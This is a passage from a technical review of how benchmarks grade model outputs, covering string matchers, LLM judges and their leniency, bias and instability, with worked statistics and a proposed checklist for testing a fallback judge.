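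Under this method, a correct answer in an unusual form can score somewhat higher than nonsense but never gets full credit. On hard-to-verify problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained with the matcher alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The method suits training, where a small difference in reward is useful, but a benchmark still needs a pass-or-fail decision on each edit.

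### How much grading noise training tolerates

Training can still work with a surprising amount of grading error if the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs, which can be graded nearly without error by running tests. They then deliberately corrupted the grades. In the main experiment, for each group of attempts at one problem, they inverted every test result with a single probability p, so that a group's results were either all inverted or all left unchanged.

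An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.890 after training on clean grades. With noise in up to 20% of the grades, it stayed within one point of that score, and at 30% it lost two points. Its score fell sharply once noise reached 40%. The intervals are wide, and at 20% noise the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The reason is that training compares the attempts within a group. Write A for the advantage that an attempt would receive under clean grades, meaning how far it stands above or below the others. Inverting the whole group turns A into −A. The expected advantage is

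(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A,

which is weaker than A but points in the same direction as long as p is below one half. At p = 30%, 40% of the signal remains.

The type of error also mattered. With 10% noise, inverting results for a whole group lowered the model's best score only slightly, from 0.900 without noise to 0.891, while inverting individual test results independently lowered it to 0.854. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with an LLM judge, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the judges differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which property of the smaller judge lowered the score.

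These results are of limited reassurance about fallback graders, because those graders make systematic mistakes. A matcher that rejects "a sample of modest size" will reject it every time, and a judge may be lenient about the same kind of mistake throughout training. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't represent such systematic errors. They also excluded mathematics, partly because earlier studies of one model family reported conflicting effects of noise on mathematics tasks.

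Grading noise that is tolerable in training may not be tolerable in a benchmark. Training can average over many noisy grades and still move in the right direction, but the same noise distorts a benchmark's reported score. If a grader inverts 20% of verdicts at random, a system with a true success rate of 90% scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

### A leaderboard re-scored with a better matcher

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used public ranking of open models that is no longer active, included a test of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. A model had to end its reply with a fixed sentence containing the answer, and five examples in the prompt showed the format. Software extracted the answer, converted it into a symbolic expression and compared it with the reference.

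The extraction, conversion and comparison steps each missed some correct answers. The extractor found nothing in a reply that ended "So it's 1/9", because the required sentence was missing. The converter failed on "100%", on matrices and on some intervals. The comparison treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, as well as "k = 1" and "1".

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's math checker with Math-Verify and re-scored all 3,751 models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports an average gain of 61 problems, or 4.66 points, but gains varied greatly between models. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer inside a LaTeX box that the old checker couldn't read. On algebra, some models gained nearly 90 points.

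The uneven gains changed the mathematics top 20 almost completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models in the lead. In the overall ranking, which also included other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

Math-Verify had a precision of about 99% in Huang and colleagues' tests, so models probably deserved most of the new credit, which they received without an LLM judge. Much of the apparent need for a judge may therefore come from faults in the matcher. Fixing the matcher first also leaves fewer answers for a judge to get wrong.

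### Missed successes in web-agent benchmarks

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to complete a task, such as finding a store's best-selling products or changing a setting. WebArena, a common benchmark, has 812 such tasks on websites that resemble real ones. Its checks look for strings in the agent's answer and inspect URLs and page contents. Agents can succeed in ways these checks don't cover, just as editors can choose unexpected words.

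The main collection of human verdicts on web-agent runs is AgentRewardBench (2025), which covers 1,302 runs from five benchmarks and found that rule-based checks tend to under-report success. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested an LLM judge, WebJudge, against these verdicts. Success rates from the benchmarks' own rules differed from the human ones by 9.8 points on average, while those from WebJudge with GPT-4o differed by 5.9. With o4-mini, WebJudge was about as precise as the rules but rejected so many successful runs that its gap from the human rates was larger.

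The human verdicts may be somewhat generous. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 of the best runs that annotators had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures. In one of these, the task asked for an item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. If the annotators' error rate in this sample were typical, part of the rules' apparent under-reporting would disappear.

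A later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two LLMs labelled every run, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the LLMs disagreed. The checker had rejected a successful run in 16 cases, or 10.7%. Another seven tasks were impossible to complete, for example because a search engine had blocked the agent.

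The rate of false failures depended on what the checker compared. On WebArena, 5 of 23 recorded failures were really successes, including one in which the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. On WorkArena, where a program checks fields in a business database, Dong and colleagues found none in 24. These samples are small, with 95% intervals of about 10% to 42% for WebArena and zero to about 14% for WorkArena. Still, the pattern fits the evidence from question answering, where strict matching worked best on values copied from a database.

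In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) show how such errors can change an experiment's conclusion. They tested GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks and reviewed the failures by hand, using screenshots and records of the agent's actions. The agent kept a written memory of its progress in every setting. In two settings, it also received a guide to the usual route through the site, without the answer.

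| Setting | Tasks passed, original checker | Tasks passed, after review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory and guide, 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Memory, 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Memory and guide, 25 steps | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

In the checker's scores, the memory-only agent failed six more tasks when it was allowed ten more steps. After review, the difference was one task. A developer relying on the original scores might have shortened the agent's runs to fix a problem that was mostly in the grader. Review also changed the guide's measured effect, from zero tasks to three at 15 steps and from eight tasks to six at 25 steps. Neither of these reviewed differences is statistically significant.

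Across the four settings, the reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures (10%), very close to the rate Dong and colleagues found for a different mix of agents and benchmarks. Both audits covered only failures, as a fallback judge does, so neither measured how often the checkers passed a run that should have failed.

### Replacing the web checker, with and without a judge

*Surfer 2* (2025), a company's paper on its own web agent, replaced WebArena's literal string comparison with LLM judging and corrected the labels of 71 tasks. Originally, an answer passed in 176 WebArena tasks if it contained certain phrases, while only 45 tasks required an exact match. The judge could therefore reject wrong answers that contained the right phrase, as well as accept harmless variations. But because the company changed the grading rules for its own agent, readers can't directly compare its result with older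 ones.

*WebArena Verified* went back to fixed rules, removing both the LLM judge and the old substring matching. It also audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. On the one agent tested, the new version reduced false negatives by about 11%. If that is a relative reduction, most of the false negatives remained.

The new checker works because the agent now submits a form with named fields, as the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* explains. The agent reports whether it was retrieving data, changing something or navigating, whether it succeeded, and any data it found. Each field has a type, and a program converts values of that type to a standard format before comparing them with the reference. In one example, an agent reports monthly orders under "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The program expands the abbreviations and converts every name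 to lower case, so all three match the reference.

The checker also reads a record of the browser's network traffic, so it can confirm what the agent did. Anyone can re-grade an old run from the saved files, and version codes identify the exact checker and tasks. The additional evidence also removes some false credit. In the original benchmark, an agent could pass certain data-retrieval tasks just by reaching the right page, but ServiceNow's version also requires the agent to report a retrieval.

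*Web$hell* (2026) adopted the stricter design to grade 789 of the 812 tasks, leaving out 23 whose source material was unavailable. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) took a similar approach in its own benchmark of 231 goals, using fixed checks that depend very little on language models.

Ishmam and Marino's checks agreed with GPT-5.1 on 99.87% of the runs they collected for training, which is consistent with one disagreement in 768. Since the judge accepted 757 of those runs, chance alone would produce about 97% agreement. Kappa is still about 0.95, but the judge rejected only eleven runs, so there is little evidence on how well the two graders detect failed runs.

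### Alternatives to a judge

The simplest alternative is a better matcher. This works well in mathematics because algebra has rules for deciding whether two expressions are equal. A revision benchmark can use similar rules for some numbers, dates, units and names, accepting "ninety" for "90" and "50–140 cm" for "0.5–1.4 m" without calling a judge. But no comparable set of rules can establish that "a sample of modest size" means the same as "a small sample".

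A typed answer format moves some of the work to the model being tested. Along with the revised survey report, the model could return a form that gives the sample size as 90 and classifies the sample as small, medium or large. A program could grade that form exactly, but the model might fill it in correctly and still leave "a large sample" in the report. WebArena-Verified can check the form against network traffic. In an editing task, the form would have to be checked against the document, which again requires grading rewritten text. A form is therefore better suited to checking whether the model understood the change than whether it made the change everywhere.

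The remaining alternative is to use a language model only to extract the answer and have a program compare it, as in MedVision. This would have fixed the cases where Hugging Face's old checker couldn't find an answer in the reply, but the checker would still have treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. For the household edit, this method could grade the number but not the description.

A benchmark could also have the extractor classify the described sample as small, medium or large without giving it the reference. A program would then compare that category with the expected one. The model would still make a judgement, but without information about which answer earns credit, and the benchmark could use this procedure for every unit instead of only those the matcher rejects. This would work only where the benchmark's designers can define sensible categories in advance.

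These methods can reduce how much grading the judge does even when they can't replace the judge. Huang and colleagues recommend rules alone where both precision and recall are high, and a fallback judge where rules miss too much. In a revision benchmark, rules and a judge can grade different parts of the same sentence, with a program checking the "90" and a judge reading the description beside it.

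## Controlled tests of LLM judges: leniency, favouritism and instability

An audit of real outputs finds the errors the judge made on those outputs. In a controlled test, researchers take answers whose correct verdicts they already know, change one thing, such as the wording or the reference, and check whether the judge's verdict changes when it should. A flaw that increases f, the share of wrong units credited, raises a fallback score, and a flaw that decreases s, the share of right units credited, lowers it.

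### Leniency

In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), eleven language models and two string matchers graded nine models' answers to 400 quiz questions from TriviaQA. The judges saw the reference answers and replied "correct" or "incorrect". Human graders agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time, so when a judge and a person disagreed, the judge was almost always wrong.

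To measure leniency, they assumed that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P and otherwise says "correct" with probability L, whatever the answer. A judge that leaned neither way would have an L of 0.5. In the notation used here,

s = P + (1 − P)L

f = (1 − P)L.

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the published estimates.

| Judge | P | L | Right answers credited (s) | Wrong answers credited (f) |
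|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 26% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | over 99% | 34% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 6% |

Seven of the eight judges with published estimates, all older models, leaned towards giving credit, and only JudgeLM leaned the other way. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of errors where an answer named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% where an answer gave just part of what the question required. Llama-3 70B caught 23.3% of these incomplete answers. The same problem would arise in a revision benchmark if a model wrote "90 households" and dropped the description of the sample. A lenient judge might credit the edit because the number is right, although half of the edit is missing.

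Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, found that models gave lower scores when they had a reference answer to compare against, and generally gave lower scores when they had to mark answers right or wrong instead of giving partial credit. Some models are unsuited even to matching answers against a reference. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the four matchers, gave far higher scores than the others on one dataset and sometimes passed every answer in a group.

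Judges can be very lenient when there is no single right answer to compare with. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and people labelled the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback (f). Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

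Those judges had to work out what was wrong with a program, whereas a fallback judge is told the new fact. This probably explains much of the difference from Thakur and colleagues' results. EditPropBench's judge also cannot have been this lenient. It credited 68% of the units it saw from the best model, but a judge that accepted three quarters of wrong units, and at least as large a share of right ones, would have credited at least 75%.

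### Reworded and altered text

The most relevant test for a revision benchmark is whether a judge follows meaning over wording when the two conflict. Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) ran this test in *SLS-BENCH*, on a benchmark in which models read a large computer log and summarise what went wrong. They used a language model to make two versions of each of the 90 reference summaries. One kept the meaning and changed as much of the wording as possible, while the other changed the meaning and kept as much of the wording as possible. Two judges then compared each version with the original.

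| Version | Word overlap with original | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new wording | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New meaning, similar wording | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Both judges ranked these versions correctly by a wide margin, whereas an overlap matcher would reverse the order, just as it scored "a large sample" above "a sample of modest size".

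The judges chose among five labels worth between 0 and 1, so the 0.17 is not a false-credit rate. The test may also be easier than grading a single sentence. The summaries average about 2,400 words, so an altered one can contain many differences for a judge to notice, while an edited sentence may be wrong only because of a missing "not".

While building their benchmark, Iakovlev and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check its reference summaries and two other kinds of material against written requirements. To test this check, they broke requirements by hand in 50 finished items of each kind, and the model detected 98% of the faults. Jain and colleagues' judges did far worse at finding errors, but they were older models and had no such specific requirements, so it's unclear which difference mattered more.

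Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested a judge on requests for edits. In the benchmark, a model predicts the next change a user will request, and Claude Haiku 5.5 decides whether the prediction describes the same edit as the real request. The judge works from a list of the individual changes in that request, and a prediction must cover all of them. As in fallback scoring, the judge has to recognise the same content in different words.

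A person checked 50 pairs that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without seeing its verdicts. The person agreed with the judge on 93 of the 100 pairs (kappa = 0.86) and disagreed with four acceptances and three rejections.

Those rates need reweighting to describe the whole benchmark, because the judge accepted far fewer than half of the predictions. The eight models averaged a success rate of about 25% with five guesses allowed per request. If the error rates from the check hold at that acceptance rate, the judge credited about 3% of the wrong predictions and 84% of the right ones. The true success rate would then be about 27.5%, so the judge would have slightly lowered the scores. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven disagreements.

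Kikuta also gave the judge predictions that a model had made for a different conversation. The judge found a match for 2% of requests, compared with 47% for the best model's own predictions. Some of those matches may be genuine, because a request to shorten the text suits many documents.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran a similar control. They used a small language model to decide whether a reviewer's complaint pointed to an error that people had marked. When they paired complaints with errors from other items, the model accepted 0 of 298 pairs as matches for news summaries and 3 of 300 for answers based on retrieved passages.

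A judge can pass this control and still be too lenient about near misses, because unrelated pairs are easy to reject. For the news summaries, the small model made no mistakes on the mismatched pairs, but in one condition it credited 96% of the real pairs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 credited only 75% of the same pairs. On the other dataset, the two models' rates were within two points. No person read the disputed pairs, so the stricter model may have been wrong.

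As for deliberate manipulation, Khatore and colleagues found yes-or-no matching against a reference generally robust to simple attempts.

### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

A judge may ignore the reference and grade from its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. Each question had two references, the original and the replacement, and a full-sentence answer matching each. They told the judge to grade by the reference it received, so the correct verdict was known for all four combinations of reference and answer.

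Some replacements were random names or terms of the same type. In one case, the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper became a person who had never played football. Others were plausible but wrong, such as a different goalkeeper. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, the set of science questions on which the judges struggled most.

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
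|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The original-reference columns differ because each kind of replacement used its own set of questions and answers.

The largest losses came from judges rejecting answers that matched the replacement reference. This missed credit would lower a fallback score. Llama-3.3-70B also gave false credit. Its 36.2% averages its accuracy on answers that matched the reference and on answers that contradicted it, so even if it rejected every matching answer, it must have credited at least 27.6% of the contradicting ones.

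The judges' own beliefs seem to be the cause, because accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was an answer the judge believed. Larger models weren't reliably better, and none of worked examples, detailed instructions or a request to reason step by step solved the problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation, but in their results some newer judges were less affected. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one.

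A fact-update benchmark changes facts, so some of its references may contradict what a judge has learned. The risk is fairly low for an invented survey of 90 households, because the judge has learned nothing about it, and higher for an edit that changes the year of a famous discovery. The plausible replacements are probably the better guide to realistic edits, and the judges in the table did 1 to 22 points worse on them. Fallback scoring also reduces the risk somewhat, because the matcher credits answers in the expected wording before the judge can reject them.

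On ordinary questions, conflicts of this kind may be rare. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) manually checked 30 answers and found one mistake by the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An ambiguous question asked about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*. The reference concerned the cast of the 2003 film, but the model answered that the two characters have no names. The judge credited this answer because it was true, a kind of mistake that raises the score. With 30 answers checked, the true error rate could be as high as 17%.

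Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in news summaries. Giving it the original article made the errors it reported more precise, but also adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors, which in a fallback benchmark would deny credit to correct answers. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. The new number of households has a single correct answer, but the description of the sample can take many forms, as a summary can.

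### Favouritism towards related models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced the term "self-enhancement bias" for a judge's possible preference for its own answers. In a benchmark that falls back on an LLM judge, this bias would raise the scores of the judge's own model and perhaps of related models.

A judge may give a related model a high score because it favours that model or because the model is better. Separating the two requires human verdicts on the same answers. A biased judge would have a higher s or f for its own family than for other models of similar quality. A weaker method is to have judges from two developers grade the same answers and see whether each is more generous to its own developer's models. This holds the quality of the answers constant but doesn't show which judge is right.

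*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) provides the weaker kind of comparison. It tests whether models recognise that sharing one person's data can expose someone else's. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each graded eight models, including themselves. Llama gave its own answers an average score of 0.831, and Qwen gave the same answers 0.810.

That difference is poor evidence of favouritism, because general leniency could explain much of it. The Llama judge gave slightly higher scores overall, and the other model on which the judges differed most was a small Qwen model.

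The judges also disagreed more when answers could take more forms. They gave different verdicts on only 1 of 3,880 answers about who was sending the data. On the most open-ended question, about what the data would reveal about other people, they disagreed on 13.4% of answers. A judge's preferences can affect the verdict more on answers like these.

Iakovlev and colleagues added Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge partly to reduce family bias, since GPT-5.2 was grading other OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 was sometimes too strict about harmless additions, while Sonnet accepted those but missed more real faults. Across 14 models, the judges' average scores differed by at most 0.12, and their rankings correlated at 0.98.

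This makes it unlikely that favouritism was strong enough to reorder the whole ranking. But the models' final scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.73, and models with widely spaced scores are hard to reorder. A bias of a few points could still decide which of two close competitors came first without affecting the correlation much.

### Biases that need two answers to compare

Much of the research on judge bias concerns a different task, in which the judge chooses the better of two answers. The best-known problem is position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, only GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts more than 60% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. Norman and colleagues measured how far newer judges departed from choosing each position half the time, and found differences ranging from 0.2 percentage points for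 Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B.

This kind of position bias can arise when the prompt asks which of two versions is better, as in Labib and colleagues' grammar study, where judges compared the model's correction with the reference. It can't arise when a judge receives one edit and one reference and answers yes or no. The order of accepted answers in an alias list can also affect verdicts. When Thakur and colleagues rearranged the list in the prompt, the larger judges' verdicts stayed the same, but most of the smaller judges were less consistent.

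Verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, has almost disappeared from pairwise tests. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and for all of them the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. However, they used only one rubric and warn against assuming the result holds for other rubrics.

Some biases can affect a judge even when it grades a single answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including length, authority and sentiment, and marked some as not applicable to certain grading formats. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. Fallback judges may be less affected, because checking an updated sample size is more like a factual question than a preference. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that bias had less effect on factual questions than on preferences, where the answers are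 often closer in quality.

### How 85% agreement can go with a kappa of 0.48

On MT-Bench, where people compare two chatbot replies, Norman and colleagues' judges matched the human preference 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. According to the paper, a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the difference, can't account for all of it. A verdict can favour the first reply, favour the second or call a tie. If judges and people each gave these three verdicts about equally often, they would agree by chance a third of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

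The rest of the difference probably comes from ties. The 85% excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement over all comparisons. A raw percentage can therefore overstate a judge's agreement with people, both by counting chance agreement and by leaving out close calls. A revision benchmark would also leave out close calls if it validated its judge only on edits that people found easy to grade.

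Chance agreement alone can make a judge look accurate in Jain and colleagues' data. People labelled 92% of the feedback valid, so a judge that approved everything would agree with them 92% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of edits and all its mistakes go in the same direction, the score will be ten points off. Thakur and colleagues found errors of about that size among judges with roughly 90% agreement. Even judges with chance-corrected agreement above 0.80 gave scores that differed from the human scores by up to five points.

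Rankings were more reliable in that study. Mistral 7B had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.66, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to its consistent errors. A consistently lenient judge may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but not for estimating how often a model succeeds.

The choice of benchmark also changes how judges rank. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. JudgeBench labels answers by objective correctness, so it is probably the better guide to checking edits. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so the choice of judge seems to matter much more there than on MT-Bench.

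### Repeated runs, new prompts and new versions

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges three to five times with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Average test–retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Earlier studies they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one.

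Random reversals raise a fallback score when most of the rejected units are wrong and lower it when most are right.

A judge can be repeatable and still judge poorly. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992, but it had the largest position bias and a JudgeBench kappa of only 0.29.

A majority vote over several runs helps only with random mistakes. If a judge has a 90% chance of catching a wrong edit on each independent run, a majority of three runs would catch it 97% of the time. If the chance were 25%, the majority would catch it only 16% of the time, so voting would make the judge worse.

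In practice, repeated votes by the same judge are far from independent. Kikuta's judge voted three times on each sample and was unanimous on 96.3% of them, so voting could change few results. In the human check, five of the seven disagreements between the judge and the person involved unanimous votes. On the four pairs with split votes, the majority agreed with the person only twice. Four pairs are too few to show how reliable split votes are, but they suggest sending such cases to a person.

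Using different models doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. A majority vote among Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejected feedback if at least four judges marked it invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Choosing four as the threshold required human labels, and a statistical correction based on such labels gave more accurate scores than the veto.

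Majority voting can also be inaccurate when verdicts are missing. In the same study, 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, often because a field was absent or didn't match. For one of the six labelled models, the majority-vote score differed from the human score by 14.8 points. After the researchers recovered most of the missing labels, the largest error was 4.8 points. Fallback benchmarks that count unreadable verdicts as rejections run the same risk.

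Prompt wording can also affect verdicts, as it did with Pall's rounding rule. Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts, from a bare 45-token request to 301 tokens of guidelines and examples. The three best judges changed little, but the others tended to agree less with people as the prompts got longer. A detailed rubric may therefore make a small judge less accurate.

The effect of new model versions is harder to estimate. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change hosted models without notice, but they collected all their verdicts within five weeks and did not measure the effect of such changes. A new version could raise or lower a fallback score even with the same edits and prompt. Maintainers can detect this by regularly re-running the judge on a fixed set of edits with known verdicts.

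### Checks for a fallback judge

A benchmark's maintainers can adapt several of these tests with little effort, using their own references. If the reference is "90 households, a small sample", a test set could include the following edits.

| Edit to grade | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 90 households, a sample of modest size | credit | The judge misses paraphrases |
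| 90 households, a sample of no small size | no credit | The judge follows words more than meaning |
| 90 households | no credit, if the rubric requires the description | The judge accepts incomplete edits |
| 1,200 households, a large sample | no credit | The judge credits unchanged text |
| A correct edit from another document | no credit | The judge ignores the reference |

A language model can write many such pairs, but a person should check that the reworded ones keep the meaning and that the altered ones change it. Each pair should also go through the matcher first, because in practice the judge never sees an edit that the alias list already credits, such as "not a small sample".

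The reworded pairs can test the rubric as well as the judge. When building EditRecBench, Kikuta had a model list the changes in each edit request and then check whether a paraphrase of the request satisfied the list. If it didn't, the model revised the list, for up to three rounds. For edits to well-known facts, maintainers could test whether the judge follows the reference it is given by running each pair twice, once with the old fact as the reference and once with the new one, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues did.

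A judge that credits none of 100 wrong edits could still have a false-credit rate as high as about 3% on edits of that kind. On Kumar and colleagues' news summaries, with no mistakes in 298 pairs, the upper limit is about 1%. Correcting a score still requires human labels on real rejected units.

Finally, a judge from another developer can grade the same rejected units. If it credits fewer edits than the first judge, by about the same amount for every model, it is probably just stricter. If the gap is large only for models related to the first judge, favouritism is more likely, and people should read the disputed edits and some of those on which the judges agree. Averaging the two verdicts can be less accurate than using the better judge alone. In Iakovlev and colleagues' calibration test, GPT-5.2 chose the right label 90% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 62%.
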